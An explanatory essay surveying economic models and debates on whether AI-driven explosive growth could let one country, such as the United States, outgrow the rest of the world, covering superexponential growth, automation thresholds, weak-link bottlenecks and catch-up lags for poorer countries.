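# Explosive AI-driven growth in one country and the prospect of economic dominance

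## What does it mean for one country to outgrow the rest of the world?

One country outgrows the rest of the world when its economy grows so much faster than everyone else's, for so long, that it ends up producing nearly all of the world's output. This does not require conquest, and the other countries may keep getting richer in absolute terms while their share of the total shrinks towards zero. No country has ever done this. The idea has drawn attention because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. An economy can build more factories but not more workers, so if machines could do the workers' jobs, growth might become far faster than any on record. The country that automated first (the leader) might then pull away from those that automated later (the followers).

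Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that one country could eventually produce more than 99% of global output. Davidson uses "AGI" to cover physical labour as well as cognitive work, which brings it close to full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making more machines. The claim depends on AGI greatly accelerating growth, which Davidson acknowledges most economists do not expect.

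### Output, growth and doubling times

"Output" here means gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all finished goods and services that a country produces within its borders in a year. Statisticians count a finished car but don't count the steel inside it separately, since that would count the steel twice. Because GDP depends on where production happens, a Japanese-owned car plant in Ohio adds to American GDP, wherever the profits go.

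The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, after adjusting for inflation. A country growing at a steady rate g doubles its output every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 20 years at 3.5% a year, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* gives as the historical average for the world, and about two years and eight months at 30%. The usual threshold for "explosive" growth is 30%, roughly ten times the recent world rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also considers a tenfold increase and compares it to the acceleration of the Industrial Revolution. The world economy would become about 31 times larger in a century at 3.5%, or in about 13 years at 30%.

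If every country's economy grows exponentially at the same rate, each country's share of world output stays the same. After t years, each country's output has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t, where g is the annual growth rate, so the ratio between any two countries' outputs doesn't change. In Forethought's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and it stays eight times the size for as long as the two grow at the same rate. This holds at 3% growth and also at 30%, when economies double every two or three years. Explosive growth therefore concentrates output only if some countries grow faster than others.

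A country's share of world output changes only when its growth rate differs from the rest of the world's, and the size of the change depends on how large the gap is and how long it lasts. A country with a quarter of world output, about what the United States has, would need nearly 300 years to reach 99% if it grew at 5% a year and everyone else grew at 3%. If it grew at 30% against 3%, it would pass 50% in under five years, 90% in about fourteen, and 99% in about twenty-five. But if the rest of the world also started growing at 30% after five years, the leader's share would stay at roughly 52%, which is remarkable but far short of outgrowing the world.

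That freeze depends on growth being exponential. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, in the simplest version in proportion to the size of the economy. An economy that starts at 3.5% growth under this rule takes about 14 years to double, 7 to double again and less than 4 to double a third time. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite output in year 29, so it can hold only for a limited period. During that period, though, a bigger economy grows faster than a smaller one under the same rule, and a lead can widen even after the followers have begun to automate. Davidson's case rests mainly on this possibility.

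The historical record doesn't settle which kind of growth to expect. Growth has been much faster in the roughly two centuries since the Industrial Revolution than in the ten thousand years of farming before it. *A note on historical economic growth* offers two interpretations: one long continuous acceleration, or the arrival of a new "growth mode". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the second view in a 2000 paper that modelled the past as a series of exponential modes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes the transitions between modes as abrupt. A new mode with a faster but steady rate raises the leader's share of world output only until other countries join it, whereas continuing acceleration could keep raising that share afterwards.

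### Output, purchasing power and hegemony

A country's share of world output can differ from its share of world purchasing power, meaning what its residents can afford to buy at home and abroad, partly because of ownership. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories on how to build robots. The robots count as German output regardless of which country gains the purchasing power. If a single American company sells the AI, it can charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain, but if several compete, the German factory owners may keep most of it.

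Prices are the other reason. A country that triples its exports while their price falls by two thirds can buy no more from abroad than before. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, and they might well worsen if it exported AI services on an unprecedented scale. Its share of world output also depends on whether statisticians compare countries at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere.

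Scholars of international political economy use a separate term, hegemony, for an "overwhelming preponderance of power" (Cohen 2008, *International Political Economy*), with the United States after 1945 as the textbook case. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) lists the economic requirements. A hegemon must control raw materials, sources of capital and markets, and hold a competitive advantage in making highly valued goods (quoted in Gilpin 1987, *The Political Economy of International Relations*). Gilpin's own account puts more weight on leadership. His hegemon is able and willing to set up and maintain the rules of an open world economy, and other states go along partly because of its prestige and partly because they benefit.

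None of this requires producing most of the world's output, and having the biggest or most advanced economy isn't enough either. Gilpin accepts that Holland was the leading economy of the seventeenth century but doesn't call it a hegemon, because it never had the influence over other states that Britain and the United States later had. *Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) tracked American power on six economic measures: total output, income per head, growth rates, and shares of world trade, international investment and monetary reserves. The measures showed different trends. The American share of the output of the OECD, the club of rich market economies, fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970 and was still 40% in 1986. Its share of the world's monetary reserves fell from half in 1950 to about 15% in 1970, but this did the country little harm because foreigners were content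 to hold dollars. Leading scholars had dated the start of the American decline anywhere from 1960 to the early 1970s.

So a country can be a hegemon with well under half of world output. It could also, in principle, produce 90% of world output and fail Keohane's test, if it depended on foreign mines it did not control. Gilpin, following the economist Albert Hirschman, argues that much of economic power lies in the ability to interrupt trade, finance or technology that others rely on. A country that outgrew the world by cutting its ties with it could no longer threaten to interrupt them.

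Writers on AI usually have another notion in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination", whether or not it tries. Military superiority is the obvious route to such a lead, and Davidson presents outgrowing the world as a route that breaks no international norms. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, adapts the phrase to mean a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's term, Sytsma's depends on how the lead is changing rather than how big it is, so a bloc could have a decisive economic advantage while still only modestly ahead.

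### From runaway projects to runaway countries

The question was originally about who gains when a new growth mode starts. Hanson noticed that pioneers of later transitions had displaced their contemporaries less than earlier pioneers had, and suggested some reasons in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). One is that when groups cannot share information, a new insight spreads only as its holders crowd out other groups, whereas copying lets those groups adopt the insight and survive. Another is that groups are harder to displace when they depend on each other than when they merely compete. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, on Hanson's reading, gained rather little relative to its neighbours, because it was really Western Europe as a whole that industrialised.

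Later that year Hanson argued the point at length with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in blog posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Their debate was about small teams and even single machines. Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its inventions to itself and uses each to improve the next until it can enter and dominate most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse and on-screen hypertext in 1968. The team also planned to build tools that improve tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones.

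Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far a winner pulls ahead, and several apply to countries almost unchanged. The gap narrows when information leaks or when the winner needs to buy inputs from the losers, and it widens when early wins help to secure later ones. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. This resembles the feedback that growth economists now worry about, in which machines make machines.

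Bostrom's book focused on single projects. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI futures, argued that a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) was possible even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo reasoned that a thirty-year technological lead was probably decisive in the industrial era, so a lead of between four months and three years would be decisive in the faster one, and leads of that length are common. Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart. And if most of a leader's progress comes from ideas that anyone can use, the gap in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

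This correction matters more for countries than Kokotajlo's original argument did. If a follower starts at the same size as the leader and repeats its path exactly three years late, the follower's economy is about a tenth smaller than the leader's at 3.5% growth, less than half the size at 30%, and one eighth the size if output doubles every year. A fixed delay therefore produces a larger gap in output when growth is faster, but if growth becomes ten times faster and the delay ten times shorter, the gap doesn't widen.

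The same review records that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had doubted that a company could break away like this, thought it quite possible for a major world power. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the 2008 debate, also shifted the discussion toward countries in interviews in 2023 and 2024, where he talked about robots, factories and national economies after AGI. By the time of Davidson's essay, the focus was on a country or a trading bloc, and the case of a single company was left to an appendix. Sytsma's model has two competing blocs from the outset.

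### What would have to be true

For one country to outgrow the rest of the world, its growth would need to be explosive or close to it. With ordinary differences in growth rates, the process would take centuries, and few leads last that long. Whether automation can produce such growth depends on how far machines can replace people, because that determines whether a country's population still limits what it can produce.

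The leader also needs a head start that keeps growing. If every country eventually reaches the same new steady growth rate, the leader keeps the share of world output it has gained by then but gains no more. For its share to keep rising, something must keep the larger or earlier economy growing faster than the others, even though they can trade with one another and pool their resources.

An automated economy still needs inputs such as copper, energy and specialised machinery, many of which other countries control. Davidson points out that no country could at present make advanced computer chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. Foreign suppliers might slow the leading country's growth or charge it high prices, which would leave it with high output but much lower purchasing power.

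Of these conditions, Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of techniques from the country that developed them to others. How long the leader has to stay ahead of imitators depends on the growth rate. Selling AI services abroad pays for the foreign copper and machinery the leader needs, but it also makes it easier for buyers to copy the techniques. Refusing to sell would protect the lead but slow the leader's own growth, and its companies would have good reason to object.

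## Could automation make an economy grow explosively?

An economy produces output from capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. A country can add capital by saving part of what it produces, but if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because somebody has to run it. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour, so doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26%. Wear and tear doubles as well, and eventually all of the country's saving is used to replace old machines. Further growth then has to come from technology that makes workers more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised September 2025), a review of growth models, puts that improvement at about 2% a year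 in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

### Machines in place of workers

Under full automation, output (Y) becomes proportional to capital (K): Y = A × K, where A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If the country saves a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, then capital and output both grow at the rate s × A − d. Adding machines no longer leaves fewer workers for each one, so the fixed number of workers doesn't slow growth. Natural resources still could, though they currently account for less than 5% of income.

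Full automation need not make growth fast. The simulations in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) start from an economy that invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital a year, and owns capital worth two and a half years of output. A, the yearly output per unit of capital, is then 0.4. If machines replaced workers and nothing else changed, growth would be 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. To reach 30% with the same saving rate, A would have to be 1.75, so that capital produced its own value in about seven months instead of thirty. Full automation keeps growth from slowing as capital accumulates, but how fast the economy grows depends on what machines cost compared with what they make. A robot that did a worker's job would raise A a great deal if it cost a few months' wages, but not if it cost twenty years' wages.

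Growth becomes superexponential if A keeps rising. Output then grows because there is more capital and because each unit of capital produces more, so the growth rate is s × A − d plus the rate at which A improves. If A started at 0.4 and improved by 2% a year, with the other numbers unchanged, the economy would take about 70 years to reach 30% growth. If A improved by 10% a year, it would take about 12 years, because A would only have to reach about 1.25. Capital would then be growing by 20% a year, and the improvement in A would add the other 10 points. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about savers this can't cancel the acceleration, because the return on saving rises too.

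### Machines that do research

How quickly A rises depends on research. In a standard economic model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is the number of researchers and A now stands for the level of technology in general. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

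For technology to grow at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β. The long-run growth rate is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, which can't outpace the population forever. Economists call such models "semi-endogenous" because ideas are produced within the model, but long-run growth still depends on population growth, which is set outside it.

AI could turn this into a loop, since better technology raises output, and the extra output buys more computers to do research. If machines do all the research but people still limit production, research effort is roughly proportional to A, so the growth rate of technology becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that λ/β is about one third for the economy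 as a whole, in which case automating research alone would not produce explosive growth.

Growth could still accelerate in two ways. First, estimates of λ/β vary a lot between industries. The ratio is about five for semiconductors, if the industry owed nothing to discoveries made elsewhere, and above one for AI software, so a loop confined to computing might accelerate even though the wider economy's would not. Second, production could be automated as well. Investing the extra output would then add capital that raises output again, and the condition for acceleration would relax from λ > β to λ/(1 − α) > β, where α is the exponent on capital in the production formula. With λ/β at one third, α would have to exceed two thirds, about double its present value. At full automation α is one, and growth accelerates however quickly ideas get harder to find.

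The supply of virtual researchers could also grow very quickly. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

It's less clear that a headcount of this kind measures the right thing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models, which is hard to believe. If that implication is false, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher are a poor substitute for a good one, and the loop depends on AI becoming both cheaper to run and capable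 of more kinds of research.

The need for experiments may also limit how fast research can go. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that a shortage of computing power for experiments or data for training could slow software progress. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. In the extreme case, technology has a maximum growth rate that no number of researchers can exceed, and automation only brings the economy closer to it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a milder case, in which the time it takes to develop each new AI system limits how fast improvements compound, and rising difficulty can later end the self-amplifying period. In the same model, organisations that share their improvements can amplify one another's progress even when none of them could sustain self-amplifying progress alone.

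None of these limits on research preserves the old growth pattern if machines also take over production. When output is proportional to capital, the growth rate rises even if technology improves at a constant rate, as the 2% and 10% cases above illustrate. The limits mainly affect whether the acceleration takes years or generations.

### How much automation would be enough?

Growth might become explosive long before an economy is fully automated, according to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, advances in one research sector speed up research in others. Better algorithms help chip designers, for example, and better chips help people working on algorithms. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning superexponential, when these technological and economic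 feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

Their condition depends only on labour's current share of income, how steeply returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that growth would become explosive if AI automated 13% of tasks in every sector, and that automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Because returns to chip research have diminished so slowly, automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

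In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the rest of the economy, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means the date at which the equations give infinite output, so the useful part of the result is the very fast growth in the years before. The six years don't include the time needed to automate software research, because the simulation starts with that already done. An economy only just past the threshold for explosive growth might also take many decades to reach very high growth rates.

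In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought, where Davidson works, puts the chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 50%. It gives about 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are rough judgements. The two hardware routes, which Forethought rates as more likely, depend on chip factories, so they need far more physical investment than software does.

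Explosive growth looks less likely in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND simulation study that came before Sytsma's work on competing blocs. The study compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their jobs. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and the economy can add more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions, letting one AI agent do the work of between one and ten people. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World.

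By 2045, Agent World's output was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a small number of runs with enormous growth raised that average a lot. At the median growth rates of 4.6% for Agent World and 2.0% for Tool World, Agent World's output would be only about 1.65 times as large after twenty years, which is strong growth but far from explosive. In about 2% of runs, Agent World ended with slightly lower output than Tool World because agents needed too much computing power or the economy invested too little in it.

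Growth is modest even when AI can replace everyone, mostly because the number of agents starts small. The computing power that each agent needs mattered most in the model, followed by the share of output that the country invests in computing. The gains also arrived late and suddenly. Economies in which AI made up between 10% and 50% of the research workforce grew only a little faster than Tool World, but where AI made up more than 90%, the advantage had passed 15 percentage points a year by 2045. Sytsma's averages therefore reflect the slower growth before the acceleration as much as the acceleration itself. They may also be too high, since the model assumes that the AI is safe and that the economy can adopt it without political resistance or costly reorganisation.

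### The tasks that remain

The 13% threshold depends on an assumption that many economists reject. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so an economy can always make up for slow progress in the tasks only people can do by doing much more of the others. Jones and Tonetti think tasks are "weak links", with an elasticity of about 0.3. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis would still need nurses, and past a certain point more diagnosis wouldn't help.

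They illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies this formula to software, about 2% of American GDP, and to cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all paid labour and so about a third of GDP.

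| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | just under 20% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

These are one-off gains rather than yearly growth rates. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the elasticity, AGI that did all cognitive work but no physical work would make a country less than a fifth richer until robots could do the physical work or AI research found new ways to do it. Even infinite productivity in 95% of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6. Growth would then fall towards the rate at which people improve at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

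Continuing automation doesn't necessarily speed up growth. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can settle at a steady exponential rate. Each time the number of human tasks halves, there are twice as many workers for each remaining task, so the limit on output rises at a steady rate. This could explain why two centuries of mechanisation did not make growth explosive.

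There is some historical support for weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with equally important tasks, capital's share of income would have risen by the same amount, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. Such a small rise fits a low elasticity better than it fits the assumption behind the 13% threshold. However, the task estimates are shaky, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as they estimate, their lower bound for how much faster machines improved than workers at the same tasks drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

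In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve the way the computer industry has, and machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes and output becomes infinite around 2060. They therefore accept that full automation would bring explosive growth, but dispute how soon the last human tasks will be automated and how much growth the country can expect before then. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Growth would not accelerate until machines had taken over the vast majority of the tasks that still depend on people.

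Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. A growing supply of AI workers is worth less and less if the tasks they can do stay the same. An earlier paper by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), gives a reason why fast automation might work. If AI becomes able to do new tasks faster than the country can build the machines to do them, people will still be doing many jobs that machines could do. Each new machine then replaces a worker, who can move to a task that still needs a person. Output is therefore limited by the supply of machines rather than by the tasks AI can't yet do.

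Rising wages would push in the same direction. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine can do a task at any price, growth will eventually raise wages enough to make the machine worth buying. They also doubt that new kinds of work will protect the human share for long, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs too. This argument is good on where the economy ends up but weaker on timing, since "eventually" could cover several decades of the slow growth that Jones and Tonetti describe.

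Much of the disagreement over forecasts is therefore about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to weak links. The elasticity alone can't resolve the disagreement, because economists have to estimate it from periods when machines could do only some of the work.

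Forecasts for the next decade are lower still. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and got 0.7 points instead. The sevenfold difference is a reason to be wary of both estimates, but even the higher one would leave growth at around a tenth of the explosive threshold. We can't infer much about full automation from either estimate, since both concern AI that takes over some tasks and leaves people with the rest.

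### American growth in 2025 and 2026

American productivity has recently grown at a respectable but not unusual rate. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose 2.1% in 2025, according to Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it previously thought. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, took the revision as a first sign of AI's effect on the national figures.

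The next quarter was much weaker. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first three months of 2026 and output at 1.0%, as Quartz (2026) reported in June. Productivity had grown at 5.2% as recently as the third quarter of 2025, so any single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

These figures rule out explosive growth having already begun, but they do little to show which forecast is right. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, growth would hardly have changed by now. Trammell and Korinek argue that a takeoff led by AI research might not appear in national statistics until shortly before it happened, because the early gains would stay inside the AI industry. A takeoff led by robots and factories should give more warning, such as a rising share of income going to capital or a surge of investment in computers and robots. Trammell and Korinek found little sign of this in data up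 to 2025.

The AI laboratories are therefore a better place to look for an early acceleration, and the reports from Google DeepMind are mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising steadily. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. Both could be true, because in the idea equation progress stays steady when extra research effort only just makes up for the growing difficulty of the problems. AI could therefore contribute more every year without yet making progress any faster.

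## Why might a head start grow into most of world output?

A head start could grow into most of world output if growth is superexponential, which favours the larger economy, or if it is fast but steady and the followers join late.

### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson's essay for Forethought uses the simplest equation for superexponential growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, where Y is the country's output at that moment, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

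Suppose two blocs produce 60 and 40 units a year, and k is 1/2400. The larger bloc initially grows at 2.5% a year and the smaller at about 1.7%, an ordinary gap.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 30 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 36 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 39 | 2,400 | 114 | 95% |
| 39.8 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

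The larger bloc needs 30 years to go from 60% to 75% of world output, and then less than ten more to reach 99%. The smaller bloc never gets poorer, and its output nearly triples over the whole period. The larger bloc's output grows 200-fold in that time and by the end is doubling about every five weeks.

The smaller bloc follows the larger one's path 20 years late. It reaches 60 units, where the larger bloc began, in year 20, and its equation gives infinite output in year 60, compared with year 40 for the larger bloc. The delay is long because growth is slow at first, so the smaller bloc takes a long time to get from 40 units to 60. If the blocs started at 51 and 49, the delay would be just under two years. The larger bloc would still eventually reach 99% of total output, but only after its own output had grown about 2,400-fold and was doubling every three or four days. Davidson thinks that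 at the limits of technology both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could double in "mere weeks". That is fast enough for the larger bloc to reach 99% in the 60/40 case but not in the 51/49 case, so a very narrow lead probably wouldn't be enough even on Davidson's assumptions.

Full automation does not by itself make larger economies grow faster, because the growth rate s × A − d doesn't depend on an economy's size. Size matters if the larger economy also improves its technology faster, for instance because it can pay for more research, and keeps the results to itself. Davidson's equation describes such a case, in which countries neither trade nor learn from one another. If research results spread freely, A would rise at about the same pace everywhere, and small countries would accelerate along with large ones. The bigger country therefore wins largely because the equation assumes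 that results don't spread, an assumption Davidson relaxes later in the essay. He also relaxes the assumption of no trade, and concludes that the leader would then need to start with more than half of world output.

### When the followers start late

The second route doesn't require growth to keep accelerating. Suppose the leader automates and moves to a steady growth rate g, while everyone else stays at the old rate h for D more years before also moving to g. The ratio of the leader's output to the followers' rises by a factor of (1 + g)/(1 + h) in each year of the lag, for a total factor of ((1 + g)/(1 + h))^D, and then stays constant.

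If the leader grows 30% a year and the rest of the world grows 3%, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.26 each year. A leader that starts with 26% of world output, about the present American share, begins with a ratio of 26 to 74. If the followers take three years to match the leader's growth rate, the ratio doubles and the leader ends up with about 41% of world output. If they take ten years, the ratio grows about tenfold and the leader's share reaches 78%. The table gives the leader's final share for other growth rates, assuming the followers grow at 3% until they match the leader's rate.

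| Leader's growth rate | One-year lag | Three-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 30% | 40% |
| 18% | 29% | 35% | 58% |
| 30% | 31% | 41% | 78% |
| 100% | 41% | 72% | 99.6% |

A lead of about a year makes little difference unless output is doubling annually. At 10% growth, which would already astonish most economists, even a decade's lead leaves the leader with well under half of world output.

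These figures also assume that every other country automates later than the leader. If a second country with 17% of world output, roughly China's share, automated at the same time as the leader, then after ten years of 30% growth the leader would have about 54% of world output and the second country 35%. The combined share of the other countries would have fallen from 57% to 11%, but no country would have outgrown the world.

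### A ten-year lag for poorer countries

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applies the second route to developing countries. The model treats production as a long list of tasks, of which machines do a fraction f and people do the rest:

Y = (K/f)^f × (A × L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

K and L are capital and labour as before, and A now stands for how productive each worker is. If machines do 40% of the tasks, the country spreads its machines over that 40% and its workers over the other 60%. As f rises, output depends more on machines, which the country can keep adding, and less on workers. This is a Cobb-Douglas formula, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution equal to one. Jones and Tonetti reject that value, which makes the formula tend to predict fast growth.

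Firms hand a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall at a steady rate everywhere, but a poorer country reaches that point later because its workers cost less and its machines cost more to finance, power and maintain. Firms compare the machine's cost with what it costs a person to do the same work, which depends on productivity as well as wages. Latham-Proença notes that an accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but gets through fewer accounts in a year, so the difference in cost per account is much smaller than thirtyfold. If the cost of machines relative to workers for the same task is ten times higher in the poorer country, and machine costs halve every three years, the poorer country automates each task about ten years after the leader.

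In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate everything, and their growth rises from 2% a year to 18%. Poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. By year 25, when the gap stops widening, their incomes are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. The full boost is 16 percentage points of growth, so a ten-year delay divides their incomes by e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95.

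The 18% growth rate is less certain than the rest of the arithmetic. Latham-Proença took it from Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which capital produces half its own value each year, 10% of capital wears out annually, and people invest 56% of output. That gives 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18%. With a more familiar investment rate of 25% and 5% depreciation, capital would have to produce 92% of its own value each year to support the same growth. The task equation also doesn't determine how growth rises from 2% to 18%, and Latham-Proença acknowledges drawing a smooth curve between the two.

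If machines did only three quarters of the tasks people do now, growth would reach 12.1% and the ten-year lag would widen the output gap by a factor of about 2.7 instead of five. At half of the tasks, growth would reach 7.7% and the factor would be about 1.8. The ten-year lag is also a judgement, based on gaps of six to eight years in the arrival of recent digital technologies plus a few years for slower uptake by firms. It would probably be shorter if the takeoff took much less than 15 years, because falling machine costs would speed up automation in the leading economies and also bring forward the crossover in poorer ones.

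The factor of five compares poorer countries with a version of themselves that adopted at once, so it doesn't directly give any country's share of world output, but the model's inputs allow a rough estimate. The poorer countries are the low- and middle-income countries other than China. They have 5.4 billion people and an average income of about $4,200, and they produce nearly a fifth of world output. On the model's central settings, their income per head would grow about fivefold in 25 years, while income per head in the leading economies would grow more than twentyfold. If every other country kept pace with the leaders, the poorer countries' share would fall to about a twentieth, ignoring population growth. The rich countries and China would share the other 95%, so a lag of this kind produces a group of leaders rather than a single one.

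Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to a draft of this work, arguing that many follower countries never fully adopt new technologies. Electricity and effective use of computers still haven't fully spread across much of the world, generations after they became normal in rich countries. The few countries that did catch up mostly began by using low wages to break into export industries, and AI might close that path by automating the low-wage work. Latham-Proença accepted that assuming full adoption after a fixed delay was probably too optimistic.

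Andersen's point matters in the long run because it removes the reason for the gap to stop widening. If the leaders grew at 18% and a follower stalled with half of its remaining tasks automated, growing at about 8%, the ratio between their incomes would double roughly every seven years for as long as those rates lasted. The leader could then outgrow that follower without superexponential growth. The objection is persuasive for Mali or Malawi but much less so for Germany, Japan or China, which have fully adopted earlier technologies and which a leader would also have to outgrow.

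The gap could also close. Latham-Proença points out that if the boost to growth is temporary, followers keep receiving it after the leaders have slowed down, and so regain all the ground they lost. The model doesn't show which of these outcomes is more likely, and it leaves out trade, capital flows and ownership, any of which could narrow or widen the gap.

### Where the United States and China stand

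No country is close to producing half of world output. IMF projections from October 2025, reported in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*, put 2026 output at $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, or about 26% and 17% of the world total of $123.6 trillion.

The US economy is larger at market exchange rates, but China's is larger at purchasing power parity (PPP). DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* gives World Bank PPP figures for 2025 of $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States. These are roughly 20% and 15% of the $210.3 trillion world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). This is awkward for a rule under which the larger economy grows faster, because the country expected to grow faster depends on the measure used. PPP is arguably the better guide to how many machines and researchers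 a country can put to work at home, while market rates are better for what it can buy abroad.

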